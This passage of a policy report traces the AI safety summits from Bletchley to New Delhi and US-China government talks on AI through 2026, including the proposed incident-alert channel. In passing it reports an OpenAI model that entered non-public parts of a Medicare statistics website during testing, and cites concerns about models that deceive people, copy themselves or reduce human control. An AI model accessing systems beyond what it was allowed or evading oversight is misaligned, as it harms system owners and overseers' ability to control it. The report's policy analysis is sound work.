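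The declaration's signatories made promises that were much vaguer than their warnings. They agreed to identify risks together, develop policies in their own countries, support an international network of safety research and meet again in 2024. They encouraged companies to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangers. The declaration did not require any government or company to test a model.

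A draft dated 16 October, quoted by Milligan and Deutsch (2023) in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, gives some evidence of whether a wide group of signatories had weakened the text. The warning of catastrophic harm was almost unchanged, except that "significant" harm became "serious". The passage on control changed more. The draft stated that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", while the final text refers only to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It is unclear which governments wanted the change. China is not an obvious candidate, because researchers in Beijing had themselves raised self-copying models with Clifford's team.

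The second day's agreement was narrower in membership and more specific. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union, along with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. None of the companies was Chinese. The governments set out plans to:

- see that someone other than the developer evaluates frontier models made in their countries, before and after release;
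- invest in their own ability to test models;
- share results, where they can do so safely, with countries where a model will be in use;
- develop common testing methods and, in time, common standards.

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute as its contribution. Sunak called the deal a "landmark agreement", but it was a chair's statement full of qualifiers such as "as appropriate", and it gave no government the power to stop the release of an AI model.

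The more concrete commitments on testing were therefore in the document that China did not join. It is a little less certain whether Britain refused to offer them to China. A week before the summit, Forrest and Devlin reported that Britain would not invite Chinese officials to the second day. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said that some sessions were for like-minded countries and that it might not be appropriate for China to attend. But on 3 November the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had been at a ministerial meeting on the second day. The Japan Times (2023) reported that he was not on Britain's list of participants or in the group photograph. The ministry would not say why China had not agreed to the testing plan.

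The wording suggests that China was excluded more than that it refused. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) credited the deal to "like-minded governments", and the testing statement envisages cooperation with governments "with aligned interests". China might also have refused an offer, but not necessarily to protect its companies from foreign inspectors, because each government was to oversee the models developed in its own country. Joining would, however, have given Beijing a claim to other countries' test methods and results, which British ministers would have found hard to defend with a spying case in the news.

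Clifford remembered the split as intentional. The organisers wanted a global layer of cooperation, which they said publicly would be thin, and a thicker layer among Western governments. The September reports of spying concerns suggest that fear of espionage also influenced the format. Both accounts could be true, since organisers who already planned a smaller meeting would have found it easy to leave China out of it. Before the summit, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted Qin An, a Chinese security expert, who accused the "like-minded" countries of following America in forming a "small circle" of allies.

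One of the more lasting results did include China. Sunak announced that every country at the summit had committed to nominate experts for a panel to support a report on the science of AI safety, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The panel's model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which had also inspired France and Canada in 2018. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) thought the panel could be the first step toward a permanent organisation that assesses advanced AI for the whole world.

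### Whether a shared statement was worth having

Sunak said some people had told him not to invite China and others had told him he would never get an agreement with it. "Both were wrong," he said. *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (Gill, 2023) judged the summit's results to be at the upper end of what had looked plausible two weeks earlier. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* treated the declaration as less important than the lack of steps to regulate AI. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Clifford, suggested that Bletchley had been the easy case, because it is easier for governments to agree that a new technology is important than to accept limits on it. Clifford thought this was fair.

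He defended the declaration on the basis of its timing. In late 2023, he said, China felt far behind because the American chip controls seemed to be working, so it was willing to talk. By the time of the interview, Chinese companies had regained confidence, and he doubted that Britain could still have got even the declaration. He hoped that having something in writing would help later negotiators when the balance of power was less certain.

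If Clifford is right, a policy built on rivalry helped bring China into a safety agreement. In Henshall and Gordon's *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023), Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security gave a possible reason, suggesting that if Chinese leaders thought export controls made it impossible to keep pace, they might push for strict international safety rules to slow the Americans down.

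But the same controls also caused tension at the summit. Wu told the opening session that all nations had "the right to develop and use artificial intelligence technology", which Drexel took as a reference to the chip restrictions. Later events also weaken Clifford's theory somewhat. In February 2025, soon after DeepSeek's models impressed the world, China signed the declaration in Paris. It was evidently still willing to sign general texts when it felt more confident, although the Paris text required less than Bletchley's.

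Experts also disagreed about whether the declaration could lead to anything more. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher, pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite bad relations. Drexel replied in effect that China is a different kind of partner. American diplomats complain that China subordinates shared problems, such as climate change and space debris, to its contest with the United States. The declaration can't show who is right, because it contained no obligation that China could have kept or broken.

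The declaration was weak, but probably not because China was invited. The governments that met without China on the second day made no binding commitments either, and Martin found both documents relatively thin on detail. Those governments also didn't have to give up the testing agreement to get China's signature on the declaration, since they held a separate meeting for it. However, the two-day format left Chinese models outside the cooperation on testing.

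### Seoul

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in May 2024. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces three texts from it. Leaders of the same ten countries and the European Union that had joined the Bletchley testing statement signed the Seoul Declaration and an annex. In these texts, they supported building a network of AI safety institutes. The next day, 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement. The signatories were Mexico, New Zealand and every Bletchley Declaration signatory except Brazil, China and Ireland.

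The ministers' statement went further on safety than anything China had signed. The ministers recognised their role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of models that could pose severe risks. They also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's abilities would make it too dangerous without safeguards, and to have proposals ready before the summit in France. Their examples were models that could meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. Of the thirteen paragraphs under the statement's three main headings, six concerned safety, four innovation and three inclusivity.

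China took part in that day's safety discussions but did not sign (Landi, 2024, *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*). Neither Beijing nor the hosts gave a reason at the time. The leaders' declaration promises to promote "democratic values", which would be an obvious obstacle, but the ministers' statement does not. China may have objected to the thresholds or the external evaluations, or been reluctant to endorse a process run by two American allies.

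Sixteen companies, from countries including the United States and China, signed a separate set of commitments in Seoul. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, leading developers that had not yet published a safety framework would do so, explaining how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. This promise was more concrete than any the Chinese government had made at either summit.

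### Paris

By the time France hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, Donald Trump was president again and Labour had replaced the Conservatives in Britain. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. According to the Law Gazette, sixty national governments signed it, including China's, as did the European Union and the African Union.

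Safety was a small part of the Paris declaration. One of its priorities, quoted in Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, lists "safe" fifth among seven adjectives for the AI the signatories wanted, after "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical". Another passage, quoted by Computer Weekly, calls for global reflection on safety together with sustainable development, innovation, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. The signatories set no thresholds for severe risk, although ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for them by the Paris summit.

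The US government did not immediately say why it would not sign, but Vice President JD Vance's speech gave a good idea of its reasons. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also told other countries that relying on cheap technology from authoritarian suppliers meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as DW reported. Vance used this rivalry framing to influence whose technology countries bought, but he objected to regulation because it would harm the industry. After Vance had left, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that he too wanted to cut red tape, but that trustworthy AI still needed some regulation.

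Britain gave nearly the opposite reason for refusing. A government spokesman said the statement did not offer enough "practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Asked about American influence, he said "This isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*. Five months later, a minister gave the same explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords and added that Britain had agreed with much of the text (Twycross, 2025).

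Not everyone found this convincing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested that the refusal might have been mostly a signal to the market and to trade partners. The refusal and the renaming of Britain's AI institute later that week are both consistent with a wish to please Washington, but the evidence is circumstantial. Britain may have wanted stronger language on security, but its refusal did not produce any.

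### New Delhi

India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. This time the United States, China, Britain and Russia all endorsed the declaration, according to ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The endorsers were at first 86 countries and two international organisations, and their number later rose to 91.

The declaration has seven themes. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists secure and trusted systems among them, along with wider access to AI, economic growth, science, social empowerment and skills development. Signatories called secure and trustworthy AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits", a reason that concerns adoption more than preventing a catastrophe. They highlighted some voluntary projects but made no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure,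 trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

The American endorsement also helps explain the refusal in Paris. The same administration endorsed a text alongside China a year later, so China's signature alone can't have been the obstacle. Washington presumably found it easier to accept a text about growth and access that respected national sovereignty and required nothing.

| Text | Signatories | China | US | UK | What it contained on safety |
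|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Warning of catastrophic harm; joint research |
| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | 10 countries and the EU, with 10 companies | No | Yes | Yes | Plans for outside testing before and after release |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes | Cooperation among safety institutes |
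| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes | Plans for risk thresholds and outside evaluation |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | Yes | No | No | Safety as one concern among many |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 86 countries and 2 organisations at first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Secure AI as one of seven themes |

China has signed none of the texts in which governments planned to test models or set limits. It may not have had the chance to sign two of them, because they came from meetings of a smaller group. Its failure to sign the Seoul ministerial statement is better evidence of reluctance, since China was present when ministers discussed it.

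### Why safety faded from the summits

The hosts' priorities explain much of the change in the summits' focus. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, so he called a summit on it and kept the agenda narrow. Later hosts chose their own subjects, and the word "safety" was gone from the summit's name by the next meeting, in Seoul. South Korea gave innovation and inclusivity the same prominence as safety. The French summit's statement was about inclusion and sustainability, and that summit was the first to discuss energy use. India wanted wider access to AI, and Fortune (2026) described its summit week as "big on investment" but thinner on binding commitments.

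The guest list also grew. Many governments without a leading AI company worry more about being left out of AI's benefits than about losing control of a frontier model. Martin had predicted after Bletchley that countries such as Nigeria, Brazil and India would want more say. At Bletchley, China's delegation had called for developing countries to have more representation in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). That position suits Beijing in its rivalry with Washington, but developing countries would have had the same interests without Chinese support.

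The participants had also never fully agreed on what they feared. Martin described a polite but fundamental disagreement at Bletchley among people who feared extinction, optimists such as Meta's representatives, and a middle group, including himself, who saw AI as a series of separate, manageable security problems. He worried that too much attention to a remote catastrophe would distract governments from everyday harms. A declaration could cover all these views by listing every risk, but the participants still had no common basis for deciding what to do next.

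Rivalry probably contributed most in Paris, where the United States had a new government that wanted other countries to buy American AI and disliked international rules. But the summits' agenda had already begun to widen in Seoul, when Biden was still president. It is hard to blame the weaker texts of 2025 and 2026 on China's inclusion, because at Bletchley China had accepted much stronger language about catastrophic harm. The United States probably changed its position more sharply than any other government between the first summit and the third.

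## Government talks on AI between the United States and China, 2023 to 2026

Outside the summits, the United States and China have tried to discuss AI's dangers with each other. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026, with no publicly known formal AI talks in between. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel to warn each other about serious incidents. As of early December 2026, neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what should trigger a warning. The two countries have no agreement limiting what AI their companies may build.

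### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to the talks when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. The White House's summary described a need to improve AI safety "through U.S.-China government talks". Neither government announced a joint pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons, though some newspapers had predicted one.

Officials then took six months to arrange a single day of talks, on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a delegation that also included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency and the internet regulator. WIRED traced the 2022 chip controls to a small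 group that included Chhabra, so China's diplomats were discussing shared risks with one of the people behind the policy they most resented.

The two governments described the meeting differently afterwards:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Subjects | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk | AI's risks, its governance and its use in economic development |
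| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions on China's AI sector |
| Basis for international rules | A growing consensus on safe and trustworthy AI | The United Nations as the main channel |

Neither government announced an agreement or a date for a second round.

American officials had told reporters before the meeting that their policies for protecting technology were not negotiable. The Chinese delegation raised the restrictions anyway, and Beijing's statement called its position on them "stern". American officials and analysts have since described the Chinese side as more interested in the chip controls than in the dangers of AI. Beijing's statement makes this account plausible, but the account comes from one side of a meeting that produced nothing, and people in that position tend to blame the other delegation. The Chinese complaint also had some logic. If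 the United States considers AI dangerous enough to discuss with a rival while also trying to limit the rival's access to it, Chinese officials have reason to wonder whether the talk of safety serves the same purpose as the controls.

### The statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi held their last meeting of Biden's presidency on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The leaders also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

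Biden's officials had wanted China to commit to human control of nuclear weapons for some time. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to match it. China had little to lose by agreeing, since there was no sign that it planned to let software launch its missiles. It was more reluctant to discuss its nuclear forces in general, and in July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. The commitment on AI let Xi show some responsibility on nuclear weapons without discussing the size of China's arsenal.

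The statement covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon but not the steps that lead up to it. An AI system could still interpret radar and satellite warnings, assess whether an attack was under way, or recommend targets. A president with a few minutes to respond would still make the decision, but might base it almost entirely on the software's output. The leaders did not define human control, and they set up no inspections or further talks to work out what it required. The statement also does not specifically address conventional weapons, on which governments have pursued separate multilateral pledges.

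It was still a safety provision, and both governments published it in matching terms. It addressed a hazard that neither country could escape by getting ahead, because a mistaken launch would also be a disaster for the country that made it. The hazard mattered because the two countries were rivals; if they were friends, they would have little reason to fear each other's launch decisions.

### Why nothing followed in 2025

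When Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing in August 2024, China's account of the trip mentioned a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". That round did not take place before Biden left office in January 2025, and the Trump administration did not immediately revive the idea. In September 2026 Reuters reported that the talks then in preparation would be the first formal bilateral meeting on AI of Trump's second term (carried in Chinese Press, *Will China and the US Hold an AI Dialogue Soon?*, 2026).

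No official seems to have explained the gap, which could have had several causes. The Americans who had run the Geneva talks left government with Biden. Trump had just revoked Biden's main AI order, and his administration wanted less international discussion of AI safety, as Vice President JD Vance made clear in Paris that February. From April the two countries were also fighting a trade war. Washington raised tariffs high enough to stop much of their trade, and Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics.

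The trade war can explain why the spring and summer of 2025 were a bad time for new talks, but not why AI stayed off the formal agenda after Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October and agreed to a truce. According to China's account of the meeting, Xi named AI as one area where the two countries could cooperate. The belief that America should win the AI race may have made talks seem pointless or naive to Trump's officials, but they are not known to have rejected any proposal for that reason.

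### Talks run by the trade negotiators

The dialogue resumed in 2026 under different leadership. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already negotiating with China over tariffs and had easy access to Trump, led the American preparations in the spring. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent later said that Trump himself had directed the dialogue.

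Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days after he left, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The spokesman gave no agenda or date. The White House had already summarized the trip in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), under a headline about workers, farmers and industry.

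Outside experts were cautious about what this would lead to. DigiChina, a Stanford forum of specialists in US-Chinese technology relations, published *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, which analysed the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for consultation. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) was more hopeful, judging that the visit had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue.

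The next known step came on 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Bessent described the arrangement as a means of communication rather than a treaty, and said that greater openness between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" was very important.

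Greer said the discussion did not cover the export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. The Americans had also refused to negotiate over the controls in Geneva, but this time China did not make the refusal the main point of its public account. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges". China did not say at first whether it accepted Bessent's proposal.

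Four days later, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman called the New York meeting the two sides' first dialogue on AI and said it was part of their trade consultation mechanism, as reported by Qin (2026) in *Commerce Ministry: China and the US Held First Dialogue on AI*. Officials had already met in Geneva two years earlier, so he presumably meant the first dialogue under this mechanism.

One advantage of moving AI into the trade talks was that Bessent and He were already meeting regularly and could put an agreement before their presidents within days. But they specialise in economics, and a useful warning system needs people who can tell a dangerous malfunction in an AI system from an ordinary hack. The move also meant that a dispute over tariffs could hold up the AI talks.

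### Two versions of the September agreement

Trump and Xi accepted the idea during Xi's state visit that week. The announcement came so late that, on 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, could still write that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House published its fact sheet that night, and China published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both, which are nearly identical:

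| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning system | Bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | Bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

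The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but China kept using "AI" in its own text. The difference could matter if an American official took "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced models, while a Chinese official expected to hear about a serious failure in an ordinary one.

The AI channel was part of a broader package. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, the two leaders also extended their trade truce by two months, continued work on cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. China promised to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. The AI channel was vaguer than the coal commitment. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree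 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

### Trump's limits on cooperation

Soon after the agreement, Michael Kratsios, now the White House's science adviser, wrote that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The administration had already asked the G20, the group of major economies, not to govern AI.

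On the day Stan's report appeared, China's foreign ministry repeated that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance. It added that it was willing to keep talking to the United States through the bilateral dialogue (Wu and Feng, 2026, *Foreign Ministry: Willing to Stay in Communication with the US Through the AI Dialogue*). China wanted the two-country talks to support wider rules, an outcome Kratsios was trying to prevent.

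Trump's position was hard to reconcile with an ambitious dialogue. During Xi's visit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. Days later, while announcing the voluntary accord with six American companies, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)). But he did not withdraw from the dialogue, and Bessent continued to prepare for it.

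The simplest explanation for Trump's remarks is that he distinguished between warning China about an accident and agreeing with China on how to build AI, and accepted the first because it left American companies free to do as they liked. But he may not have had a settled view, and he may also have tailored his remarks to his audience, which was a foreign guest in Washington one week and the heads of American AI companies the next.

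### What happened in November

China's negotiators had treated the September agreement as an outline. A person involved in them told Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, that time had been very short and that the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November. The account listed three:

1. defining a major risk, and what behaviour by a model counts as a serious loss of control;
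2. deciding which incidents each government must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if it fails to do so;
3. placing AI within broader exchanges that give China a full part and let more countries be heard.

The second item would make reporting through the channel close to a binding duty. An account with these connections would be unlikely to publish such a list if Beijing strongly objected, though the article is not an official negotiating position.

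The Chinese foreign ministry was less forthcoming. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Beijing Daily's *When Will the First Meeting of the China-US AI Dialogue Take Place?*. Her answer suggests that the diplomats who had run the Geneva talks were no longer in charge.

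Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command of the technology. He said they had also agreed to set up a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents. The dialogue as a whole was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Testing before release came closest to ordinary AI safety work of all the subjects raised in 2026, but China's public summary of the agreement did not include it.

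Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the foreign ministry's account also records Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence" but describes no specific mechanism. At the wider summit that day, Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts his warning about innovation with Xi's emphasis on human control.

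After returning home, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Such an agreement would extend the 2024 principle well beyond nuclear weapons. But Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions" in the same interview, and a drone's choice of a single target might fall under the first but not the second. Xinhua's account of the meeting contains only a general remark by Xi about human control and mentions no military agreement. The evidence for this agreement is therefore weaker than for the 2024 commitment, which both governments published.

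It is unclear whether the separate dialogue session promised for November took place. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks mention one, and no public report of one seems to have appeared by early December. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. Officials did meet by video on 13 November for the new Board of Trade, which is to negotiate the tariff cuts, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

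### What a working channel would need

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements named no staff for the channel, no threshold for an incident and no procedure to follow after an alert. Published accounts of the meeting do not provide these details either. The governments may have agreed on some of them in private, since the channel could work without making them public, but companies and agencies that might use it would eventually need to know which incidents to report.

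A June 2026 incident shows why a threshold is hard to set. During internal training and testing, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's health-insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the website had belonged to the Chinese government, an American official might have seen a minor accident that the company had already dealt with, while a Chinese official who discovered the intrusion without warning might have seen an American cyberattack. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as EconoTimes reported, that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

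The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear accidents. They set up a direct communications line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree until 1971 on what each had to report, which included any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Nuclear explosions are much easier to recognise than AI incidents, and governments controlled all the weapons. Private companies run most advanced AI systems, so a government can warn its rival only about what companies have told it or what it has discovered itself. The US government began work on a system for companies to report such problems only in the autumn of 2026.

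China and the United States have a poor record with crisis lines. In August 2022, Beijing cut off several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon. A government could also signal anger by not answering on an AI channel. Judging by their title, Kelly and colleagues favour building a habit of talking before a crisis. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive.

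### Scientists and former officials

Scientists, company staff and former officials from the United States and China had been meeting to discuss AI's dangers well before their governments did. Diplomats call these meetings "track two" because they run alongside official talks and commit no one to anything.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a series of unofficial talks since 2019, led at first by the retired American general John Allen and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Participants discussed military AI, including its dangers for nuclear command, years before Biden and Xi did. In 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere also met Chinese experts privately in Geneva. Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together senior computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Tsinghua's Andrew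 Yao. Participants at its March 2024 meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, or deceive the people who built it.

These meetings had some advantages over official ones. Scientists could discuss how a model might escape control without first objecting to chip restrictions or defending them, and participants could try out ideas that their governments were free to disown. Matt Clifford had noticed in Beijing, before the Bletchley summit, that Chinese and Western lists of dangers overlapped. Years of such contact probably contributed something to that overlap. Scientific publication also contributed a good deal, since researchers in both countries read the same papers.

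It is much harder to show that track two produced any official agreement. The nuclear statement resembles ideas that former officials had discussed, but the United States had also made the same commitment with Britain and France. Yuyuan Tantian based its 2026 article partly on interviews with a former OpenAI engineer, a leading participant in track-two talks, and Jerry McNerney, a California state senator. McNerney suggested that California might build trust and rules with China first, since Washington could move slowly. The article reported more optimism about cooperation than there had been a few months earlier. Unofficial contacts evidently continued while the governments were not holding formal talks, but none of the September texts credits them.

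### What moved the talks and what held them up

The explanation that best fits the record is that progress depended on the leaders' decisions. The agreement to talk in 2023, the nuclear statement of 2024 and the three steps of 2026 all came at meetings between the two countries' presidents. In the first nine months of 2025, when Trump and Xi did not meet, the official dialogue on AI made no progress. Part of this pattern arises simply because officials save announcements for summits. But the treasury secretary's role in 2026 and his statement that Trump had ordered the dialogue suggest that the president's interest mattered. Trump also valued his personal relationship with Xi, telling him in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

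Trade bargaining explains the timing of the AI talks better than their content. The truce and China's suspension of its rare-earth controls were both due to expire on 10 November 2026, so Bessent and He had to meet in September anyway, and the same negotiators could add AI to the agenda. Both governments also wanted something to announce. But an incident channel was not an obvious thing for either to demand in exchange for tariff cuts. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that leaders might choose easy subjects first to build trust. A vague agreement on AI incidents may have been similarly easy to reach.

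Incidents involving AI models help explain the American proposal for an alert system. By September, several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, and Nikkei reported that the Americans planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents with China. An alert system addresses such dangers. But if most of the incidents became public only after May, they cannot explain why Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue that month. A more plausible reason is that Washington was already worried that spring about models that could find and exploit software flaws.

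Disputes over Taiwan seem to have damaged the AI talks less than other talks. They ended the arms-control discussions in July 2024, yet Xi accepted the nuclear statement four months later. In Shenzhen, he warned Trump about Taiwan and called for coordination on AI safety in the same conversation, and according to Xinhua, Trump replied that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. A serious crisis over the island would do more damage to the AI talks, at the time when a working channel would be most useful.

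The dispute over chips did not stop the 2026 talks either. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Reporters were also asking about a new American agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains. Mao said that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed groups, according to Zeng's *Foreign Ministry: China and the US Are in Communication About the Leaders' Meeting* (2026). Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) still expected the chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and the changing politics in Washington to test the détente.

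### A hotline is easier than a speed limit

Rivalry gave both governments reasons to want a crisis channel. Hostile countries are more likely than friendly ones to mistake a runaway AI agent for an attack, and the mistake is more dangerous between them, so they have more need of a formal way to explain such an incident. Bessent similarly said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports a more competitive reason from former officials, who said that safety talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses in AI.

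That argument can persuade an American who distrusts China, but it may also discourage China from revealing anything. A rival can learn from an incident report what a model can do and how it failed. If each government suspects that the other will use its reports as intelligence, both will report late and say little. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes experts who saw room for cooperation on shared vulnerabilities such as cybersecurity, despite the mistrust and American accusations that China had stolen AI technology.

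The channel also appeals to a government that wants to win because it does not slow AI development. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team becomes safer by giving up some of its score. A phone call after an accident requires no such sacrifice, but an agreement to delay dangerous models until they passed a test would, and each side would have to trust that the other was waiting. Bessent relied on this difference when he told CNBC that requiring human involvement in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

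Trump gave America's lead as his reason for not wanting more guardrails, which is direct evidence that rivalry worked against stricter limits. The evidence would be stronger if he had rejected a specific limit offered by China, but no such offer is publicly known. Xi called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards, which could mean many things, and China's government was no more eager than the American one to slow its own companies. Trump also resisted regulation on matters unrelated to China. The talks might therefore have produced no limits on development even without the rivalry.

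The incident channel is better evidence that rivalry can help a safety provision, though so far the governments have only agreed to create it. Yuyuan Tantian argued that nobody can learn how the risks develop without a record of cases, which requires reports. If the two governments used the channel to compare several real failures, they would have a better basis for deciding which models need testing before release, and perhaps which ones neither country should build yet. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

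## The China argument against US state and federal AI laws

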